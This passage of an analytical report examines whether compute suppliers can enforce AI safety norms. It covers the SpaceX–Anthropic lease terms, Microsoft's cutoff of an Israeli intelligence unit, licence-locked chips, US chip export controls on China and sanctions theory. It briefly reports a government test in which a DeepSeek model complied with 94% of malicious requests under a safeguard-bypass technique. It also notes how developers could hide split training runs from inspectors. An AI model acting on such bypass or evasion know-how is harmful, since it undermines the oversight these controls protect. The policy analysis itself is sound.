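It isn't clear that any contract contains this condition. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found that the press release didn't include it, and couldn't establish whether the agreement did. Later accounts of both companies' stock market filings describe the price, the term and the right to cancel, but none mentions harm to humanity. Neither company has said who would judge whether harm had occurred. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that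 Musk would decide for himself, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

The cancellation right is much better documented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. A week later, Musk said SpaceX had committed to only 180 days, with the 90-day notice period available after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. CNA quoted him promising Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" and warning that SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight".

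Anthropic later also took capacity in Colossus 2, the larger data centre to which xAI had moved its own training. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that payments were to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that the full $120.5 billion is not guaranteed. According to Infobae, neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, the contracts can be cancelled on 90 days' notice, so Infobae calculates that they could end in late April and late June at the earliest.

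Once those periods are over, SpaceX can end the agreement for any reason, so it won't need a clause about harm to humanity. This makes Musk's threat believable but a poor way to enforce a norm, because Anthropic can't know what he would count as harm, what evidence he would want or what it could do to keep the machines. If SpaceX gave notice in 2027, outsiders would also struggle to tell whether Musk was worried about Claude or wanted the chips for Grok.

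The harm to Anthropic would depend on SpaceX's share of its computing capacity, which isn't public. At the original price, the lease would have accounted for about 38% of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The lease probably supplied a smaller share of capacity, because Anthropic pays more for compute without a long commitment. If that share was 30% and replacement took nine months, the 90-day notice would limit the loss to the 0.6 months calculated above. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

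SpaceX would also lose a lot of money. Its AI business, which includes X and Grok, earned $3.2 billion in all of 2025, according to Barchart, and Anthropic is due to pay almost that much every month. SpaceX could recover some of the money by renting the machines to other customers. Google has also bought capacity from it.

On 11 November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X. It claimed that the lease would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. As of 17 November, Infobae knew of no cancellation notice from either side.

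### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has cut off services to a customer over its conduct, although the customer wasn't an AI developer. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired a law firm to investigate, and some of its employees protested.

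On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith said that Microsoft had relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and hadn't looked at the customer's content. Those records could show how much storage the ministry used, but the information about what was stored there came from the journalists and their sources.

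Microsoft had investigated its work for the Israeli military earlier that year. In May it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The later investigation went further because reporters had identified a specific unit and project and told Microsoft where to look. A cloud provider that suspected an AI developer of skipping a test might need similarly specific information from one of the developer's employees or from the evaluator.

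Microsoft disabled specific parts of the Israeli military's storage and AI subscriptions but kept its other contracts with the military. It didn't publish a condition for restoring the services.

The unit had already moved at least some of the work by then. According to the Guardian, the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of data. The newspaper's August report in effect warned the unit, which reportedly transferred the data out of the country within days, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced its decision. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so it isn't certain where the data went.

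Microsoft stopped providing services for surveillance it had prohibited, which may have been all it wanted. There is no sign that the unit stopped the surveillance itself. The unit could switch suppliers quickly because several large companies sell storage as a standard product. Clusters with tens of thousands of AI chips are much scarcer, so a leading developer would have more trouble switching within a week.

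### No known case involving a leading AI developer

As of late November 2026, no compute supplier is publicly known to have withdrawn capacity from a leading AI developer over safety. This doesn't prove that such a threat would fail, since a developer could have given in to a private warning without the public knowing. But suppliers may also never have made such a threat, because carrying it out would lose them a very large customer.

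In June 2026, Amazon reportedly took its researchers' findings about Fable 5 to government officials, and there is no report that it threatened to withhold compute. This suggests that a supplier may prefer to involve the government rather than cut off a developer itself. The government's order applied to Fable 5 wherever it was running, whereas Amazon could have stopped only the work on its own machines.

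### Chips that could refuse unlicensed work

A chip maker could restrict chips it had already sold if they needed a licence to keep working. The licence would be a digitally signed permission that had to be renewed regularly, and the chip would slow down or stop if it ran out. Ansari describes one proposal in which an unlicensed chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel has already used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

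Ansari lists this kind of enforcement among measures that still need research and development. He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work had started when he published his paper in April 2026, the controls would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

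Older chips would remain a problem for longer. Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn in *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in guarantees that a developer or country could stockpile chips without the mechanism and train models on them. They propose a registry of such chips. Countries would also have to trust that a rival hadn't hidden a weakness in the design that could disable their data centres. Ansari expects the main objection to remote shutdown to be political, because many governments won't accept that someone abroad can turn off their computers.

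A licence would make it possible to halt computing jobs already in progress, even if the cloud provider didn't help. Before deciding whether to renew it, the issuer would still have to find out whether the developer had run the test.

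## How Chinese AI developers responded to chip restrictions

No compute supplier is known to have cut off a leading AI developer over safety. But since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips away from every developer in China. This is the largest test so far of what developers do when they lose access to compute.

The restrictions aim to limit capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, said the early ones restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a broader aim of limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for leading AI models, including civilian ones.

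None of the rules requires a developer to test its models or adopt any other safety practice. Running the six-week test would bring a Chinese developer no closer to getting chips, so *a*, the chance that compliance ends the restrictions, was zero for safety practices. The restrictions are good evidence about replacing a lost supplier, but they can't show whether a developer would accept a safety norm to keep its compute.

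### The rules since 2022

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to weaker chips, more equipment and more countries |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and 140 blacklisted entities |
| January 2025 | Tells chip factories to check their customers more closely |
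| December 2025 | Allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Most of these rules closed a gap in an earlier one. The 2022 rule defined a banned chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the 2023 rule used the density of a chip's processing power instead, which caught the H800. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) says the December 2024 rules were meant to weaken China's ability to make its own advanced chips.

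President Trump then partly reversed the policy. His administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from President Biden's last days in office. In December 2025, it also allowed sales to China of the H200, which is more powerful than the chips China could legally buy before. The government collects a 25% fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

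Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries that they weren't allowed to buy. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies to about 20 other places, including Russia and Iran. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient is an American company.

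The limit on rented compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one.

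The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the legal power to regulate rented compute. It earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it supported a bill in Congress that would give it authority over these rentals (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this would surprise the many companies that built a business on such rentals.

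### Stockpiles and licensed purchases

Chinese developers bought heavily before each new restriction. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first ban. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion worth of the chips Nvidia made for China. The United States banned those chips too two months later.

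An installed chip keeps working for years, so a stockpile of chips doesn't run out as Japan's oil did in 1941. The owner falls behind only because its rivals keep buying. If two developers start with equal compute and one doubles its supply every year while the other adds none, the first will have eight times as much after three years.

Stockpiled parts eventually run out. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of processor silicon for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei had ordered them through other companies because US rules barred TSMC from supplying it. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two pieces, and about a quarter of the chips failed during assembly, so the stock was enough for about 750,000 working chips.

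The January 2025 rule in the table, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), added further checks for chip factories, which must now presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is an AI chip. The November 2026 rule gave them fewer ways to show otherwise.

Exports licensed by the US government are the largest known recent source of chips for Chinese companies. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to these companies, according to a congressional committee cited in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). That would fill about four data centres the size of Colossus 1, which SpaceX rents to Anthropic. But some of the approved chips may not have been delivered, and the total doesn't show how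 many were H200s.

### Diverted chips

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the high end would be less than the number of chips the US government approved between December 2025 and May 2026. But smugglers could supply newer chips than the licences covered, and could sell to buyers who would never get a licence. Reuters reported in November 2026 that a university with close ties to the Chinese military had bought H200s a month earlier despite being on a US blacklist.

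Enforcement has been slow. In 2024, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that some of the chips had gone to China. The Commerce Department didn't blacklist the company until late November 2026, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, and the Justice Department was still investigating it then.

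Nvidia will now require cloud companies outside the United States to run software that confirms the identity and location of their chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1 alone.

### Capacity rented abroad

Renting chips was less risky than smuggling them and gave developers access to the newest ones. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres for Chinese customers. The analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. He also called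 ByteDance a top customer of American cloud providers.

The historian Chris Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that Chinese technology companies now get about a fifth of their AI compute from overseas data centres, and that this share could have reached a third in 2027. He calls these estimates credible but doesn't say who made them.

The loss would be worse for developers that train abroad, as ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly done. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, most likely trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. None of these developers can easily move that training to China, because a data centre there would need the same chips.

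### Huawei and domestic chips

In May 2019 the United States restricted what Huawei's suppliers could sell it, and a year later it stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, largely because it could no longer get advanced processors for its phones. In August 2023 it released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. ZTE, which was cut off in 2018, never managed to replace its American chips.

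Huawei took about three years to replace its phone processor, but it has not come close to making enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Miller estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2027 will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Even if that percentage doubled every year, Huawei would need between four and five years to match Nvidia.

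Two shortages explain most of the limit on China's production of AI chips. The first is of advanced chipmaking equipment. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines because ASML can't sell them to China, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The second is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The December 2024 rules stopped them from selling it to China, and Chinese memory makers were several years behind. A factory that doubled its output of processors would therefore gain little without twice as much memory.

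Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia system from the same period. It uses nearly four times as much electricity, but China can supply the electricity more easily than it can make the chips.

Training on Huawei's chips has also been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips. It still used Huawei's chips to run the model. In November 2026, the leading Chinese labs still relied heavily on Nvidia, particularly for the early stages of training, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

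### More efficient training

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. A few months earlier, Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model on H100s, which have faster connections between chips. DeepSeek's engineers saved compute by using only a small part of the model for each word it processed. They also rewrote low-level software to work around the H800's slow connections. The 2.8 million figure leaves out earlier experiments and failed attempts, which may have used much more compute than the final run.

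A run of this size would fit under the new limit on renting. It would take about five months on 760 chips, and less with today's methods. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, two years of progress would cut the five months to about 17 days, though the resulting model would only be as good as one from 2024.

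These estimates also give a rough idea of how far a shortage of compute sets a developer back. Suppose a rival has k times as much compute and has just trained a new model. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, the developer can match that model after t years, when g to the power t equals k. So

t = ln k ÷ ln g.

| Rival's advantage in compute | Delay if g is 3 | Delay if g is 10 | Delay if g is 60 |
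|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 15 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 25 times | 35 months | 17 months | 9 months |

This assumes that both developers know the same methods and that the developer's own compute doesn't grow. More efficient training doesn't close the gap by itself, because the rival can use the same methods with more chips. DeepSeek has published many of its methods. American developers keep more of theirs secret, which would make the delay longer, but Chinese developers may also be able to learn from the answers American models give. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on large numbers of Claude's answers.

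### The supply shock of November 2026

*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November, before the new rule, Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia was already under pressure over Megaspeed.

After the rule came out, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and the other companies that build its chips into servers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Financial Times' sources didn't know whether the halt was temporary. Other sellers told cloud companies that they wouldn't supply any chips if even part of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report summarised in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). This went further than the rule required, because the rule allows a data centre to rent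 Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence.

The sellers have good reason to be this cautious. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. Refusing all Chinese business is simpler than checking how much compute each customer gets and whom it is for.

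Within days, some of the bankers who had agreed to finance a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, stopped issuing about $500 million of credit. Aolani had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, which might drop the deal. Sellers also had to find new buyers for thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips meant for data centres serving Chinese firms (Leon, in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*).

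Data centres in Asia tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers instead. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the price of renting a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Some of that drop may have had other causes, since prices had already begun to fall in October. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, so the data centres will probably find new customers for most of this capacity.

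The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It had not announced any as of early December, but it could tighten controls on rare earth exports again when the truce with the United States runs out on 10 January.

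By then there were no reports that Nvidia had resumed the shipments. On 30 November it said it was applying the new rule worldwide. Data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau will decide each application individually, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), but one cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply. Most of the loss to Chinese developers is therefore still to come, and any effect on their models would take longer to appear.

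### How far the controls have slowed Chinese developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. By the formula above, a seven-month gap would fit a compute advantage of between two and 11 times, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

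Nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have lagged behind American companies with free access to chips, so the current lag doesn't show how much the controls achieved. American companies also have more money and started earlier on large language models, which could explain part of the lag. The lag is measured only by the quality of the best released models. A developer short of compute may release a good model and then struggle to serve enough customers or run enough experiments for the next one.

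Chinese developers have been fairly open about their shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 its engineers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than leading American models because they had trained it with less compute. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

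These statements are strong evidence because the speakers had little reason to make them up. A company raising money or competing for customers would normally avoid admitting that its models have less knowledge. It might exaggerate a shortage to get government help, but that would hardly explain why Chinese companies paid to rent so much capacity abroad.

Jensen Huang, who has made the best-known case against the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Chinese chipmakers took over many of the customers Nvidia lost, and those sales help pay for better chips. Huang wanted to keep selling to China so that its developers would stay dependent on American technology. He also had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Nvidia did lose market share. Huawei's return to making phones also shows that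 a cutoff can lead a company to develop what it used to buy.

China's government was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its industrial plan in 2015. In September 2025 Chinese regulators told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A government willing to turn away chips that its companies could legally buy would probably have supported Huawei even without the controls, though perhaps less urgently, and Huawei might have had fewer willing customers.

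The two sides disagree less than it seems because they are discussing different industries. The controls can speed up Chinese chipmaking while slowing down the AI developers who have to wait for the chips. Huawei's production is 4% of Nvidia's, which is not yet enough to make up for what the developers have lost. The argument that the controls will backfire is therefore mostly about the 2030s, and depends on whether China can make its own advanced machines and memory by then. *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who said that the November rule wouldn't stop China's progress in AI, but gives no figures to support this.

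### Whether safety practices changed

Some Chinese developers took on new safety commitments while the controls were in force. Zhipu AI joined 15 other companies, most of them American or European, in signing safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments that covered testing models for dangers before release. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models.

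Nothing ties these changes to the chip controls. The United States never offered chips in return for them, and each has a more likely cause. China has required safety assessments of public chatbots since August 2023, mainly to control their output, and the domestic commitments came from a government-backed industry alliance. DeepSeek's researchers added safety information to their paper on the R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, after comments from peer reviewers. None of these changes would be credited to the controls under Pape's standard.

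A DeepSeek model also showed signs of weak safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The center is part of the government that imposed the chip restrictions, but it described its tests in detail. A compute shortage might leave a developer with less compute for safety testing, but no evidence shows that this explains the result.

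The licences for H200 sales came closest to giving Chinese developers terms they could meet. In early 2026 the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments and passed their views on to US officials. The administration set the conditions to ease fears that the chips would strengthen China's military. It could also have asked buyers to let outside evaluators test their models, but public accounts of the negotiations mention no such request.

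Renting computing capacity overseas offered a similar opportunity for leverage. Miller notes that some analysts had wanted to let Chinese companies become dependent on overseas data centres, because the United States could then threaten to cut them off. The Trump administration did little to develop this leverage before it blocked such rentals. It could still license access again on conditions, but developers that have been denied capacity once will be more careful about depending on rented capacity.

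The controls may also have made compliance with safety norms harder to check. A developer that trains on smuggled chips, or on rented ones that might attract American attention, has good reason not to disclose where and how it trains. An outside evaluator would need that information to confirm that the developer had reported all its large models.

### How leverage through compute could shrink

*The Closing Window*, a paper Barnett published in August 2026, asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper starts from a plan in which governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and verify each other's compliance. They would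 also restrict research that makes it possible to train dangerous models with less compute.

The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. Smuggled chips leave few official records, and governments may hide stocks of their own. He notes that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips. If 100,000 were enough to train a dangerous model, supervising millions of others wouldn't help much.

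More efficient training also forces governments to keep lowering compute limits. If they treat any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations as safe, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 in a year, they have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to cover models with the same ability. If it falls by a factor of 60, the limit has to drop to about 1.7 × 10²⁴. Each reduction brings smaller groups of chips under the rule. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable if this continues for long enough, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers would still know the methods.

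Developers could also split a training run across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored sites or looking for unusual internet traffic between them, but skilled developers could probably hide some of that traffic.

Chip restrictions are hardest to use against a dangerous model that already exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run a copy. The largest models with published weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that promised to delete such a model could not prove that no copies remained. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so a later chip ban can't take those models away from anyone.

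Barnett recommends locating existing chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and building chips whose location can be verified. He also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent compute from large data centres, where chips are easier to monitor. The November 2026 rule does the opposite for Chinese companies, because any that respond to the loss of compute by turning to smuggled or domestic chips will be using hardware that the United States can't monitor or switch off.

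The paper gives no dates or probabilities for any of this, and Barnett argues that there may be no clear warning before it is too late. His main concern is preventing everyone from reaching a certain level of ability, which becomes harder every year as the compute required falls. A supplier trying to get one developer to run a test is in a different position. A leading developer wants to stay ahead of its rivals, who benefit from the same methods, so it will keep needing as much compute as it can get, and its suppliers could still threaten to withhold it.

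## Why buyers and suppliers hold together or break ranks

A supplier that withholds compute loses a customer. It bears that loss whether or not the developer runs the test, while most of the benefit of a tested model goes to other people. Suppose a cloud provider makes a profit of $400 million a month from a developer and would need three months to rent the machines to someone else. Refusing to serve the developer costs the provider $1.2 billion. Let G be what the safety norm is worth to the provider itself, perhaps because a disaster would bring strict new rules for data centres. Let x be how much its refusal raises the chance that the norm holds. The provider gains by refusing only if

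x × G > $1.2 billion.

If G is $2 billion, x has to be more than 0.6. A provider that expects its rivals to take over the developer's work will put x close to zero, so it has no financial reason to act alone. If compute is scarce and the provider can rent out the machines again within two weeks, it loses only $0.2 billion, and an x of just over 0.1 is enough.

G can also be negative. A chip maker sells more chips when developers train more models, so a norm that slowed training would reduce its sales. And some suppliers could hardly afford to cut off a major buyer, whatever G is. SpaceX's owner has claimed a right to take compute back from Anthropic, but the company makes more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'*.

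### The profit from breaking ranks

A group of suppliers has a much larger x than any one of them, but each member can earn more by leaving the group. Suppose a developer buys 100 units of compute, 25 from each of four suppliers. Each unit costs $6 to provide and sells for $10, so each supplier makes a profit of $100. If three suppliers withdraw but the fourth keeps selling its 25 units and adds 30 from its spare capacity, the developer gets 55 units instead of losing all 100.

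The fourth supplier can now raise its price, because the developer has no other supplier. At $16 a unit it makes $550, more than the $400 that all four together used to make from this customer. The other three have lost $100 each, unless they can sell the units elsewhere. If one of them comes back with its 25 units, the developer has 80 units and the price starts to fall. Every member of the group therefore knows that the first to break ranks makes the most profit.

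To keep the fourth supplier in the group, the others would have to pay it more than $550 or threaten it with a penalty above $550. If they had only a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be over $1,100.

### What can hold a group together

Governments face the same problem when they impose sanctions together. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Martin (1992) studied 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that governments often cooperated because they were pressured to. One government usually takes the lead, and the others would rather it bear the cost. The leader has to persuade them with threats or rewards, which may have nothing to do with the dispute.

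Those threats and rewards work only if the other governments believe them. Martin (1993) argues in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* that a government leading sanctions becomes more believable by choosing measures that are expensive for itself and acting through an international institution, because backing down would then embarrass it. In the 99 cases, costly measures were associated with high levels of cooperation. An AI supplier could apply this idea by suspending its own sales before asking others to suspend theirs.

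Martin also points out that a dispute in which nobody took the lead would never appear in the data, because no sanctions would have followed. No supplier is known to have cut off a leading AI developer, and this might also be because nobody took the lead.

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, notes that a group has every reason to announce penalties for members that leave, but less reason to impose them once a member has left, since they cost the group more money and may not bring the member back. He thinks rewards work better with governments that openly change their policy. Jordan and Turkey, for instance, received payments to offset their losses from joining the sanctions on Iraq.

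A monitoring body can find hidden sales and, perhaps more importantly, give members a reason to trust each other. A supplier willing to refuse a developer as long as its rivals do the same may start selling again because of a rumour that a rival has done so. Regular reports from a neutral body could prevent this.

Secondary exclusion extends the group's reach to firms that never joined, but its record is mixed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. American firms lobbied Congress to relax the measures, and Martin infers that Congress would not have supported a trade war over them. The United States had also resumed selling grain to the Soviet Union, so it was asking its allies to give up Soviet sales while making its own. The administration dropped the sanctions that November. A 1996 US law against foreign companies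 that invested in Iranian energy worked better. Drezner credits it with helping to keep most foreign capital out of Iran, although Iran's foreign policy didn't change.

A private supplier has fewer ways to punish outsiders than a government does, but it can refuse to sell to them. Nvidia's resellers were backed by a new US rule when they stopped supplying cloud companies that had Chinese customers in November 2026. A government can also overreach, as Hegseth did when he tried to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

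### When more cooperation means less success

Drezner found that no statistical test had shown a significant benefit from more countries joining sanctions, and that at least four earlier studies had found the least cooperation in the most successful cases. Cooperation did make sanctions bigger. In the Hufbauer data, the sanctioning countries accounted for 18% of the target's trade when the main one acted alone and 56% when cooperation was significant.

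He tested three explanations. The first was that governments look for partners mainly in the hardest disputes, where the target was never going to give in. But cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or against hostile targets, and it wasn't associated with longer sanctions. The second was that partners can agree only on a rigid demand, such as a complete withdrawal, which leaves no room for compromise. But sanctions over violations of sovereignty, where this should have been most obvious, didn't last longer than others.

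The explanation that survived was that groups fall apart after they form. Drezner distinguishes smuggling by private traders from backsliding, in which governments openly change their minds. Even without an international organisation, the target's losses rose from about 1% of national product with no cooperation to 3.3% with significant cooperation, whereas smuggling should have kept them low however many countries joined. Drezner argues that targets held out despite these losses because they expected the group to break up.

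The American grain embargo of 1980 shows how quickly suppliers can break ranks. By Drezner's account, even Argentina promised restraint at first, but it changed its mind within days, after the Soviet Union offered 25% above the market price. The other exporters followed, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain that year.

Drezner found that more cooperation went with larger concessions when an international organisation supported it, but that cooperation without this support was worse than acting alone. He sums this up by preferring "a small and sturdy stick" to a large and brittle one. On his model's scale for success, going from no cooperation to significant cooperation without an organisation lowers the score by 1.67, and the extra damage to the target's economy raises it by only about 0.41. With an organisation's support, the two effects together leave the score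 about 0.66 higher than for a country acting alone. An organisation therefore seems to help more by preventing the harm from a fragile group than by making a group much better than a single determined country.

These estimates are uncertain. Only 24 of the sanctions had an organisation's support, all the cases began between 1914 and 1990, and all the senders were governments. Cooperation was more common when an outsider was helping the target, which suggests that some senders looked for partners because they were already struggling. Drezner's model controls for outside help, but it can't rule out other difficulties of this kind.

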